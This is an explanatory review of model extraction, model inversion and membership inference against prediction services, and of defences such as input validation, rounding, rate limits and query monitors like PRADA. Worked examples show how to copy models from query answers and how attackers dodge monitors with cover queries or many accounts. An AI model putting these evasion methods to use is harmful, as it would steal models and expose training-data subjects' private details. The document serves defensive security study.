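# Monitoring valid and invalid inputs as a defence against model inversion and model extraction

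## Background: the attacks and three meanings of a valid input

A prediction service is a trained machine-learning model that outsiders can query over a network but cannot inspect. Examples include a bank's model for scoring loan applications, a hospital group's model for estimating which patients will need readmission, and a language model that a company sells access to. The operator keeps the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the training data on its own servers. But an outsider who asks enough well-chosen questions can use the answers to build a working copy of the model or learn something about the people whose records were used to train it.

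In one family of defences, the operator rejects malformed inputs, monitors incoming queries for signs of probing, and filters or alters the responses. Most of these measures don't change the model, so they are easy to add to a service that already has customers. They assume that an attacker's queries differ from a customer's in ways a program can detect. Whether that is true depends on the attack and on how the operator defines a valid input.

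### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which the classifier returns a probability, or confidence value, for each class, and the class with the highest value is the label. A service that examines photographs of moles might return "benign 0.91, malignant 0.09". A more guarded service would return only the label "benign".

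A language model returns text. Some services also supply the log probabilities of the chosen words, and let the caller adjust the temperature (how random the choice of words is) or push the model towards particular words. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, treats these options as degrees of query access (NIST, 2025). An attacker generally needs fewer queries when each answer contains more detail.

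An outside attacker controls the content, order, pace and number of the queries, and how many accounts they come from. Shokri and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the format of the inputs and the range of values each can take, which is a fair assumption when operators publish both for their customers. The main constraints are money and rate limits, which together set what researchers call the query budget. The operator can see the queries, the accounts and the times, but not the purpose of the queries.

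### Four attacks

Model extraction, or model stealing, means training or computing a copy of a model from its outputs to queries. Tramèr, Zhang and Juels (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated it against the online services of BigML and Amazon. A simple model can be copied with school algebra. For example, a logistic regression with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An attacker who sees p can recover z, since z = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the input (0, 0) returns 0.269, the constant is about −1. If (1, 0) returns 0.731, z is 1 and the first weight is 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.622, the second weight is 1.5, and the attacker has all three parameters after three queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, report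 that extracting models of this kind typically takes one to four queries per parameter.

Attackers can rarely extract a large neural network by solving equations for its parameters. Instead, they collect or invent inputs, send them to the model, and train a substitute on the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting model theft, describes this procedure. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Engineers routinely do this with their own models, and it becomes a form of extraction when the operator of the original model has not given permission.

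The thief avoids the expense of gathering data and training a model, and no longer pays for each prediction. The thief can also test attacks on the copy. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), writing for Microsoft, point out that anyone with a copy of a spam or malware detector can work out offline how to get past the original.

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to reconstruct features of its training data, such as a face. Suppose a face-recognition service has a class for a certain employee, and the attacker knows her name. The attacker submits a blank or random image, reads the confidence value for that name, then repeatedly changes some pixels and resubmits the image, keeping the changes that raise the value. Marshall and colleagues define the attack as a search for the input that maximises the model's confidence in the target class. If it works, the attacker gets a recognisable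 likeness of someone whose picture they never had. This is a weaker result than a leaked photograph, because NIST notes that inversion produces representatives of a class, similar in content to the training images, and cannot directly reconstruct those images.

The term "model inversion" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, has a page called *Input Extraction* that gives "model inversion" as another name for inferring what somebody typed or uploaded from what the model returned. The page distinguishes this from the extraction of data. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) records both meanings. Its example of the second is a model that recommends a drug dose, where someone who sees the dose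 tries to work out the patient's medical details. The two attacks harm different people. They also look different to a defender, because recovering training data through a service takes queries that the operator can watch, while an attacker who works back from an output that is already public may send few or none.

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to behave differently on records they were trained on, often predicting with higher confidence. Shokri and colleagues built "shadow models", which imitate the target but have known training data, and used their outputs to train another model to distinguish responses to training records from responses to other records. On a dataset of hospital discharges from Texas, their attack was over 70% accurate. The attacker already holds the record and learns only whether it was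 in the training set, but this can be sensitive information. If every patient in the training set had the same disease, membership reveals a patient's diagnosis.

In training-data extraction, the attacker makes a generative model reproduce passages or images from its training data. The attacker may be looking for private details or copyrighted text. An attacker typically gives a language model the opening words of a document, perhaps a line that precedes somebody's contact details, and lets the model continue. The model sometimes reproduces the real text, including the person's telephone number. NIST also cites researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence and feeding the model's output back in.

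An attacker can combine these attacks. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify them by direction, from model to data or from model to model, and observe that a successful extraction enables later inversion and recovery of training data. This is a problem for an operator who relies on monitoring queries, because an attacker with a good copy can run the inversion on their own computer. The operator's logs will then hold only the queries used to make the copy.

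### Three senses of "valid"

An input is well-formed if it is complete and has the format, types and value ranges that the service has defined. For a hospital model, this could mean that every field is filled in, age is a whole number between 0 and 120, and the diagnosis code appears in the official list. A program can check all of this by comparing the query with the specification, and it will give the same result every time. The check also matters for security. Tramèr and colleagues noted that commercial services accepted queries with some fields missing, and Microsoft's guidance recommends answering only complete, well-formed queries.

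An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data the model learned from, and out-of-distribution if it does not. An out-of-distribution input could still pass every format check. Examples are a hospital record for a four-year-old with the blood pressure, medication and work history of a retired miner, or an image of random coloured dots sent to a face recogniser. The operator can only estimate whether an input is in-distribution. To do so, it needs a sample of ordinary data, a measure of distance from that sample, and a threshold beyond which an input counts as out-of-distribution, and it can choose any of these badly. Legitimate inputs can also be out-of-distribution. NIST's definition of the term mentions data from a different time or environment, which would cover data from a newly opened clinic or the first month of an epidemic.

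An input is valid in the third sense if the person submitting it wants the prediction for its ordinary use, rather than to copy the model or learn about its training data. Suppose a service recommends doses of an HIV drug, and its developers trained it on the records of HIV patients. An employee of an insurance company obtains an applicant's medical file and submits the record unaltered. Every field is complete and every value is plausible, so the input is well-formed. It is also in-distribution, especially if the applicant is one of the patients in the training data. But the employee only wants to see whether the confidence values are suspiciously high, because that would suggest the applicant was in the training data and therefore has HIV.

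The applicant's own doctor might submit the same record, and a rule based only on a query's content can't treat the two queries differently. There may not be a series of odd queries to notice either, because in two of the three methods Shokri and colleagues used to prepare their shadow models, the attacker needs to query the target only once.

Honest users can also send malformed queries, for example when a doctor's software drops the age field. Refusing such a query enforces a data standard, which may be worth doing, but it does not detect an attacker.

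A defence can therefore check form and estimate resemblance, but it can only infer purpose from behaviour. A query monitor makes this inference. It is a program that examines queries, singly or in sequence, and raises an alarm on suspected probing. The evidence might be an unusual volume of queries, inputs that vary one field at a time, or a dozen new accounts whose queries fit together suspiciously well. Zhao and colleagues list knowledge of normal query patterns among a defender's assets for this reason. An observational defence only examines queries and judges whether their purpose seems honest, leaving the model unchanged. A response filter blocks or alters the model's output before the user sees it.

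Monitoring depends on how far a user's behaviour reveals their purpose, and there are reasons to doubt that it reveals enough. Marshall and colleagues define model stealing as recreating a model by "legitimately querying it", so each query may be acceptable on its own. NIST mentions limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as mitigations for extraction, but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can circumvent them.

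### What an alarm is worth

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of honest traffic that does. An operator looking at an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the account belongs to an attacker. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common attackers are.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. A monitor that detects 90% of the attackers raises 90 true alarms and misses 10 attackers. Even a false positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms from the 999,900 honest accounts.

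| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms (approx.) | Chance that a flagged account is an attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In general, if a is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, the chance in the last column is a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Raising the true positive rate barely changes this chance. If a monitor caught all 100 attackers at a 1% false positive rate, about 99 of every 100 alarms would still be false. For half of its alarms to be correct, it must flag no more than about one honest account in 11,000.

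False positive rates also depend on what is counted. The table counts accounts, but a monitor can also judge each query separately. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per query and independent errors, such a monitor would have about a 63% chance of flagging an honest customer at least once in 1,000 queries. Because a low rate per query can still produce too many false alarms per customer to be useful, readers need to know which unit a published rate refers to.

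How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. Cutting off 10,000 paying customers to stop 90 thieves is hard to defend commercially. Human review is gentler, but at ten minutes an alarm, the first row of the table would take nearly 1,700 hours. McGraw and colleagues list the likely result as a risk called "cry wolf", in which a component that raises too many alarms may end up ignored, and they single out intrusion and misuse detection as the area where this matters most. An operator can accept more false alarms when the response is milder than a ban, such as slowing an account down or rounding its confidence values.

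### Leaks through time

Monitors and filters of this kind inspect the content of queries and answers. A system can also leak a secret through its response time, which is called a timing side channel. For example, a password check may compare the typed password with the stored one character by character and stop at the first wrong character. A guess with the right first letter then takes very slightly longer to fail. The attacker tries all 26 letters in first position, repeats each measurement enough times to average out network noise, keeps the letter with the slowest response, and moves on to the second position. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 different guesses, while blind search could need 26^8, or about 209 billion. A filter that inspects the wording of replies would find nothing to remove, because every reply is just "wrong password". Making the check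 take the same time for every guess prevents this, for instance by always comparing all eight characters. A model whose running time varies with its input can leak in a similar way, and Zhao and colleagues include observing timing among the capabilities of a model extraction attacker.

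## The first attacks and the rule of the well-formed query, 2014 to 2019

Three papers published between 2014 and 2016 showed how much an outsider could learn from a model's answers. They also tested the simplest defences, which Microsoft recommended in writing in 2019.

### Working back from a warfarin dose

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion in a study of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack targeted a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The model suggested a starting dose from a patient's demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. An attacker who had the model, the dose and the patient's other details could infer a genetic marker.

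Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart restated the method in 2015 in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. The attacker completes the patient's record with each possible value of the marker and runs the model on each version. The attacker then scores each value by multiplying the probability of the error between the model's prediction and the known dose by the share of patients who have that value, and guesses the value with the highest score.

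Suppose a marker has variants A, B and C, which 50%, 30% and 20% of patients carry, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mg. For one patient, the model predicts 5.0 mg a day with A, 4.0 mg with B and 2.5 mg with C, and the known dose is 2.7 mg. The scores are about 10% for A, 36% for B and 54% for C. The attacker guesses C, although A is the most common variant. In the warfarin study, guesses made this way were nearly as accurate as those of a model trained on the original data to predict the marker directly.

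This is closer to the second meaning of "model inversion" given earlier (inferring someone's details from an output), and it leaves very little for a defender to notice. The example takes three queries, all complete and within range, and a rate limit strict enough to block them would also block the clinic.

In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues tried a different defence, differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that the result depends very little on any one person's record. They concluded that it prevented the attack but put patients at too high a risk of adverse outcomes.

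The method tries every possible value of a field, so it suits fields with only a few. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues applied it to two decision trees from BigML's public gallery. A decision tree sorts a record by a series of questions, such as "is age over 40?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. One tree came from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other came from a survey that asked about watching pornographic films. The attack needed four queries per person on the steak tree and two on the other. When it concluded that someone had answered "yes", it was right 86% of the time about cheating and 39% of the time about pornographic films.

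When the attacker had a downloaded copy of each tree, including the number of training records on each path, every "yes" the attack produced was correct, but it found only 21% of the "yes" respondents in the steak survey and 0.7% in the other. The record counts, which seemed harmless, made otherwise doubtful guesses reliable.

### Reconstructing a face from a confidence score

Trying every value is impossible with photographs. The images in the 2015 face experiment had 10,304 pixels, each with any value from 0 to 1. The team therefore reconstructed a face by searching for the image that the model matched to a chosen name with the highest confidence.

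The attacker starts with a blank image. At each step, the attacker calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would change the confidence, and then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. The search ends when the confidence stops rising. Someone who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient directly.

The team trained three kinds of face recogniser on photographs of 40 people. The simplest was softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. Reconstructing a face from this model took 1.4 seconds on average. The team then showed paid online workers each reconstruction beside five photographs and asked them to pick out the person or say that the person was absent. For the softmax model, the workers were right about 75% of the time, and the most skilled were right about 95% of the time.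 Guessing would have scored under 20%. The two more complex models gave blurrier faces, which workers identified less accurately.

An outsider who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the score changes. This takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,600 per step. On the softmax model, faces reconstructed this way looked identical to those made with the true gradient. For the more complex models, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing a single face would take 50 to 80 days at 70 milliseconds per query.

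Rounding the confidence interferes with this estimate. Suppose a small change to one pixel raises the confidence from 0.31240 to 0.31243. A service that rounds to the nearest 0.05 returns 0.30 both times, so the pixel seems to have no effect. If this happens with most pixels, the attacker can't tell how to change the image. Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on the softmax model. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

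They concluded that a face recogniser could return useful confidence values and still resist reconstruction. The evidence was thin, because they tested one simple model that recognised 40 people against an attack that made no allowance for rounding. They acknowledged that they had not examined adapted attacks. An obvious adaptation is to change many pixels at once, so that the confidence moves far enough to cross a rounding boundary. Later inversion attacks, covered in a section below, go well beyond the one they tested.

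### Copying a model by solving equations

Tramèr and colleagues turned from the training data to the model itself. The three-query example in the background section used the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which make the algebra easy but could look odd in practice. The attack doesn't depend on them. A logistic regression with d features has d weights and one constant, so it has d + 1 unknowns. Each confidence value p gives one linear equation:

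w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b = ln(p/(1 − p))

Any d + 1 queries will do, provided that none of the equations can be derived from the others.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, using income in thousands of dollars and years in the current job. Here d = 2, and the attacker submits three unremarkable applications:

| Income (thousands) | Years in job | Confidence returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
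|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 0.16798 | −1.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.37754 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 12 | 0.64566 | 0.6 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 20w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.1. Subtracting the second from the third gives 10w₁ + 7w₂ = 1.1. The solution is w₁ = 0.04 and w₂ = 0.1. Putting these back into the first equation gives b = −3, so the attacker now has the whole model.

All three applications are complete and in range, and could have come from real people. They would also pass a check for resemblance to the training data. A monitor would have no sequence to analyse either, because the attacker can choose all three in advance and send them as one batch.

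Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on two-class logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested. They estimated that it would cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the size of the training set.

Models with more classes have more unknowns, but each answer also supplies more equations. For softmax regressions, the attack needed 260 queries on average and 650 for the largest model. For small neural networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units, it needed an average of 5,410 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. The equations for a neural network can't be solved directly, so the attacker fits the copy by repeated adjustment and may end up with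 a slightly different model.

### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree gives the same answer to every record that reaches a given leaf, so its confidence values don't vary smoothly with the input and an attacker can't recover the tree by solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence values to identify leaves. If two records receive the same label with the same confidence, to several decimal places, they have probably reached the same leaf.

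Their example is a tree that uses an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker submits a red object of size 50 and notes the answer. Keeping the colour fixed, the attacker then tries sizes 0 and 100 and gets different answers, so the tree must split on size somewhere between them. Repeatedly halving the interval locates the splits at 40 and 60. The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries the other colours. Each new answer reveals another leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way until no new leaves appear. Every query is complete and in range.

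BigML also accepted incomplete queries, which allowed a faster method. If a record lacked the field the tree needed next, the service returned the prediction stored at the point where the record stopped. An attacker could therefore send an empty record and get the prediction for the top of the tree. Filling in one field at a time then showed which field the tree used first, because only that field changed where the record stopped. The attacker could work down the tree from there. BigML's responses also listed the field at which an incomplete record had stopped.

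The researchers tried both methods on eight trees from BigML's gallery. The percentages show how often the copy's output matched the original's on test records.

| Tree | Leaves | Complete queries only | Incomplete queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 101,057 (100%) | 29,609 (100%) |
| Steak survey | 193 | 3,652 (92.5%) | 4,013 (100%) |
| Social survey | 159 | 7,434 (99.98%) | 2,752 (100%) |
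| Email importance | 109 | 12,888 (99.1%) | 4,081 (99.8%) |
| Email spam | 219 | 42,324 (87.2%) | 21,808 (99.7%) |
| German credit | 26 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |
| Medical cover | 49 | 5,966 (100%) | 1,788 (100%) |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 31,956 (100%) | 7,390 (100%) |

These figures are the best available measure of what a ban on incomplete queries achieves against this attack. With the ban, the attacker needs 1.5 to 4.3 times as many queries for seven of the trees. The exception is the steak survey tree, whose 193 leaves had only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence. The complete-query method therefore mistook many leaves for one another and stopped early with a worse copy, though that copy still agreed with the original more than 90% of the time.

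The team then attacked the live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On BigML, they offered the German credit tree for sale from one account and used another account to copy it exactly. This took 1,722 complete queries, or 1,150 with incomplete ones, and the faster run lasted about ten and a half minutes.

Amazon offered logistic regression but transformed the inputs first, for example by sorting ages into bands and giving each band its own weight. The attackers found the edges of the bands by changing a value until the model's confidence jumped. They then sent queries with only one field filled in, which gave equations with only one unknown band weight. Extracting each of four models took between 278 and 1,485 queries and cost 3 to 15 cents.

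Incomplete queries made the Amazon attack easier but were not necessary. An attacker restricted to complete queries could start from one ordinary record, change one field at a time, and note the change in ln(p/(1 − p)) for each band of values. Adding the relevant changes to the starting value gives a two-class model's prediction for any other record.

### What the attacker pays when answers say less

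A service can also return less detailed answers. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence values to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks against softmax models. BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to three or two places weakened the attacks, but they remained far more effective than attacks that used only labels.

In the loan example, the bank rounds its confidence values to two decimal places and returns 0.17, 0.38 and 0.65, from which the attacker gets w₁ = 0.0395, w₂ = 0.102 and b = −2.97. For an applicant with an income of 40,000 and 30 years in the job, the true model gives 0.83 and the copy gives 0.84. If the bank rounds to one decimal place, the copy gives 0.66, a serious error. But the attacker can recover some of the lost precision by raising the income in small steps until the reported value changes from 0.6 to 0.7. At that point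 the true confidence must be very close to 0.65.

Rounding confidences to three or four decimal places was enough to severely undermine the attack on most of the classification trees, because more leaves then shared the same identifier. Two others required rounding to two places. Rounding confidences did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

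Returning only the label is the most drastic version of this defence. The attacker then has to find the boundary between classes by looking for inputs where the label changes. In the method that needs the fewest queries, the attacker trains a rough copy, has the service label the inputs that the copy classifies with least confidence, and retrains. For two-class linear models, this took an average of 827 queries to reach 99% agreement, about 20 times as many as equation solving. For softmax models, the ratio was about 100. For small neural networks, reaching 99% agreement on test data took an average of 108,200 queries, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a model with that many queries would save money over paying for predictions.

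Rounding a model's outputs coarsely enough to stop one attack can leave another working. Equation solving still worked when outputs were rounded to two decimal places, which is finer than the 0.05 rounding that made reconstructed faces unrecognisable in 2015.

An attacker can also use extraction as a shortcut to inversion. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the softmax face recogniser from the 2015 paper. They then ran the face search on the copy and recovered all 40 people, with results that looked the same as the original's. By their count, running the same search through the service would have taken about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 in total. That count includes only one gradient estimate per face, so the real saving may be larger.

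### Microsoft's rule of 2019

Tramèr and colleagues suggested that services could withhold confidence values and refuse incomplete queries where customers didn't need them. Three years later, Microsoft gave similar advice to engineers who review the security of its products. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells reviewers to ask whether the team has defined a well-formed input, how it enforces the definition, and what happens to inputs that don't meet it.

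Against model inversion, they recommend strong access control, rate limits on queries, and a gate between the caller and the model. The gate should reject every input that doesn't meet the model's definition of correctness, and return only the minimum information needed to be useful. Against model stealing, they recommend reducing the detail in responses, returning results only for "completed, well-formed inputs", and rounding confidence values, on the grounds that most legitimate callers don't need several decimal places. They don't specify how many places to keep. They also don't list rate limits as a defence against model stealing, although most of the published query counts came from model-stealing attacks.

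The format rule stops any attack that depends on malformed queries, such as working down a BigML tree from an empty record or sending single-field queries to Amazon. It also rejects impossible values, which matters more when the service rounds its answers. Without this check, an attacker with a rough copy of the loan model could submit an income of 2 million and a job tenure of minus 770 years. The two large effects would cancel out and leave a confidence near 0.5, so even a rounded answer would give the ratio of the weights to within a fraction of one per cent. A range check forces the attacker to use realistic values, for which rounded answers reveal less about the weights.

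Equation solving passes the rule because it only needs answers to enough different records, and those records can be ordinary. The complete-query method for trees and the warfarin attack also pass. The face search passes any gate that checks only the image's dimensions and the range of its pixel values, since a nearly blank image meets both conditions. An operator could also require the image to look like a face, but the gate would then be estimating resemblance, which involves thresholds and false alarms.

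The rule is still worth having because it blocks the cheapest attacks and barely affects honest customers whose software already sends complete records. But evidence from BigML's trees suggests that it raises the attacker's bill only by a small factor.

### What OWASP's controls add

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a more recent set of recommendations called the AI Exchange. In August 2026, its *Input threats* included separate controls for detecting anomalous inputs, detecting suspicious series of inputs, limiting the rate of use and monitoring use. It also recommended obscuring confidence values, much as Microsoft had.

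OWASP's control for anomalous inputs covers malformed queries, as the 2019 rule did, and also queries that differ significantly from the training data. OWASP suggests distance measures for text, images, audio and tables, and advises operators to test the detector on normal traffic and set the threshold where the false positive rate is still acceptable. It justifies the control partly by claiming that attackers "obviously behave differently than normal users do". The loan example is a counterexample to this claim, and OWASP concedes elsewhere on the page that some malicious inputs are not anomalous.

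The control for series of inputs differs more from the 2019 format rule, which judges each query alone. OWASP recommends grouping queries by user and looking for many small variations on one input, which may indicate inversion, especially if the model's confidence keeps rising. Inputs that look very random, very uniform or spread across the whole input space may indicate extraction. OWASP also advises comparing queries across a window of time, rather than only with the one before, so that an attacker can't hide the pattern by mixing in unrelated requests.

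These signals fit several early attacks. The face search produces thousands of nearly identical images, and the search for splits in a tree changes one field while keeping the others fixed. The random inputs that Tramèr and colleagues used for equation solving could also stand out. But an attacker who switches to plausible records, and needs only 41 of them, gives the monitor very little evidence.

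On rate limits, OWASP is more specific than Microsoft. It recommends a limit for each user, a further cap on total use in case several accounts are working together, and an entry in the security log whenever someone reaches a limit. It also suggests estimating how long an attack would take under the proposed limit. Its example is an attack of 10,000 queries, which takes about seven days at one query a minute. The same calculation for the attacks in this section gives very uneven results:

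| Attack | Queries | Time at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a survey answer from a tree | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Copying a two-class logistic regression | 41 on average | 41 minutes |
| Copying a two-class linear model from labels alone | 827 on average | 14 hours |
| Copying the German credit tree with complete queries | 1,722 | 29 hours |
| Reconstructing one face through the service | about 20,600 | 14 days |
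| Copying the face recogniser, then recovering 40 faces | 41,216 | 29 days |
| Copying a small neural network from labels alone | 108,200 on average | 75 days |
| Reconstructing 40 faces through the service | about 800,000 | 18 months |

A limit of one query a minute would be too slow for a bank with thousands of applications to score, yet it would delay the theft of a logistic regression by less than an hour. It does much more against the face attacks, but an attacker with 20 accounts could still copy the face recogniser in about a day and a half unless the operator also caps total use. OWASP recommends making accounts harder to create, for example by verifying customers' identities, which hinders this workaround.

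To monitor use, the operator logs who sent each query, when, what it contained and what the model returned, then combines the warnings from the separate detectors. These records let the operator investigate an attack afterwards, which a gate that only rejects bad inputs doesn't allow. OWASP also recommends matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal might justify only a log entry or closer observation, while a stronger one might justify slowing the account, adding noise to its answers or suspending it.

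OWASP gives no detection rates for these controls and warns that customers who test a model systematically can look like attackers. A bank's auditor who changes one field at a time to check for discrimination sends much the same queries as an attacker mapping a decision tree.

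## Watching a customer's sequence of queries, 2017 to 2019

An attacker who wants to find where a bank's decision tree splits on income might submit five applications that differ only in income: $50,000, $75,000, $62,500, $56,250 and $59,375. Each application could come from a real person, so a check on single queries would pass all five. Together they close in on a point near $60,000, which is hard to explain as ordinary business.

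In 2017 researchers began to build monitors that record each customer's queries to a model and look for patterns that suggest an attack. These monitors work best against large attacks. Copying a big decision tree or a neural network usually takes thousands of queries, and the attacker has to choose many of them carefully to learn as much as possible from each.

### Counting queries close to a boundary

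*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) adapts a digital watermarking defence to decision trees. A watermark is a hidden mark in an image that a detector program can recognise. An attacker who wants to remove the mark can send the detector many altered copies to find out how much alteration hides it. To counter this, watermark researchers had built detectors that count the queries close to the boundary between detecting the mark and missing it.

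The team marked out a narrow margin along every split in the tree. For each leaf, the monitor calculates the share of queries that fall inside the margin, and it raises an alarm if the average share across the leaves exceeds 30%. In tests on five small datasets, half of each dataset stood in for an honest customer's queries, and the average never rose above 20%. When the team ran the tree attack by Tramèr and colleagues, the monitor blocked the attack after it had extracted between 9% and 20% of the leaves.

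The attacker can dilute the pattern with cover queries that fall outside the margins. An attacker who sent 40 random cover queries for every useful query recovered the smallest tree in full, but only 8% to 48% of the leaves on the other four. Attackers who had some of the training data did much better, because they could use real records as cover. With half of the training data and the same ratio of cover queries, they extracted all five trees in full. The defence therefore depended on the attacker not knowing what normal queries look like, which a competitor in the same business probably would know.

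### Estimating what a customer could have learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor for machine learning as a service (MLaaS). The monitor estimates how much of the model a customer could reconstruct from the answers so far, and reports this to the model's owner as a percentage called the extraction status. It warns the owner when the status passes a chosen threshold. The method doesn't require knowing which attack the customer is using, if any. The team developed two ways to calculate the status, both for decision trees.

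The first uses entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes in a group of records are. A group with equal numbers of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a group with only one class has an entropy of 0. The monitor trains its own decision tree on the customer's queries and the answers. It then runs a validation set, which the owner supplies, through this tree and calculates the information gain:

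gain = entropy of the whole set − average entropy of the groups at the leaves, weighted by size

The extraction status is the gain of the customer's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree.

Suppose the validation set holds eight past loans, four repaid and four unpaid, so its entropy is 1. The customer's tree has two leaves. Three repaid loans and one unpaid loan reach the first, and one repaid loan and three unpaid loans reach the second. Each group has an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19. If the owner's tree separates the loans perfectly, its gain is 1 and the customer's extraction status is 19%, but the customer's tree already classifies six of the eight loans correctly. An owner who sets the warning at 50%, believing this means a half-accurate copy, would act far too late.

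A small validation set can also inflate the score, because a leaf that receives only one validation record has zero entropy even if the tree mislabels that record. Kesarwani and colleagues used 5% to 10% of each dataset for validation, or about 21 to 41 of the 412 records in their smallest dataset.

The second method measures how much of the input space the customer has covered. BigML's answers identify the leaf that each query reached. For each customer and leaf, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of every feature in the queries so far. These ranges define a box, and the monitor compares the volume of a customer's boxes in each class with the total volume of that class:

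status = sum over classes of (share of training records in the class × share of the class's volume covered)

For example, a tree might approve applicants with incomes above $50,000 and refuse the rest. If incomes range from $0 to $100,000 and job tenure from 0 to 40 years, each leaf has an area of 50 × 40 = 2,000, with income measured in thousands of dollars. A customer's approved applicants have incomes from $60,000 to $90,000 and tenures from 5 to 25 years, covering an area of 30 × 20 = 600, or 30% of the "approve" leaf. The refused applicants cover 10% of the other leaf. If 70% of the training records belong to the "approve" class, the status is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%.

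This method needs only two numbers per feature for each leaf, however many queries the customer sends. But it only works with numerical features, and the measured share of a leaf's volume shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. A customer whose queries span 90% of a leaf's range on each of 37 features has covered only 0.9^37, or 2%, of its volume.

Both methods can also score a group of customers by pooling their queries, in case one attacker controls several accounts. There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose five customers from 1,000, which is too many to check. The monitor instead starts with the highest-scoring customer and repeatedly adds the customer who raises the combined score most, until the group reaches the required size. A group of five takes about 5,000 comparisons.

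Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four of the BigML trees that Tramèr and colleagues had copied: tax patterns, the steak survey, the social survey and email importance. They simulated attackers who sent random queries and others who used the path-finding method for trees. The coverage score followed the accuracy of the attacker's copy fairly closely, but the information-gain score exceeded it early in the path-finding attack. That attack recovers one leaf at a time, whereas the monitor trained its tree on every answer, so the higher score reflected what a more resourceful attacker could have learned from the same queries.

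In the test of pooled scores, ten accounts attacked at once. After 1,000 queries from each, the highest extraction status was 28% for a single account, 51% for a group of three, and 69% for a group of five.

These tests included no honest customers, so they give no false positive rate. A bank that scores thousands of varied applicants could reach a high extraction status without intending to copy the model. Pooling its queries with those of another honest bank would usually raise the status further, so a high joint status is not evidence of collusion. The status is better suited to measuring how exposed a model is. Kesarwani and colleagues suggested, for example, that owners could use it to set prices.

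In 2018 the team presented a version of *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* at the ACSAC security conference that also covered neural networks.

### How PRADA tests distances

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues at Aalto University released *PRADA* in 2018 and published it in 2019. Its detector, also called PRADA, examines only the distances between a customer's queries. Juuti and colleagues objected that earlier monitors suited decision trees but not neural networks with many inputs, and that honest customers might also explore large areas of the input space.

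PRADA relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between honest queries to look similar. An attacker who makes queries by altering earlier ones produces a different pattern.

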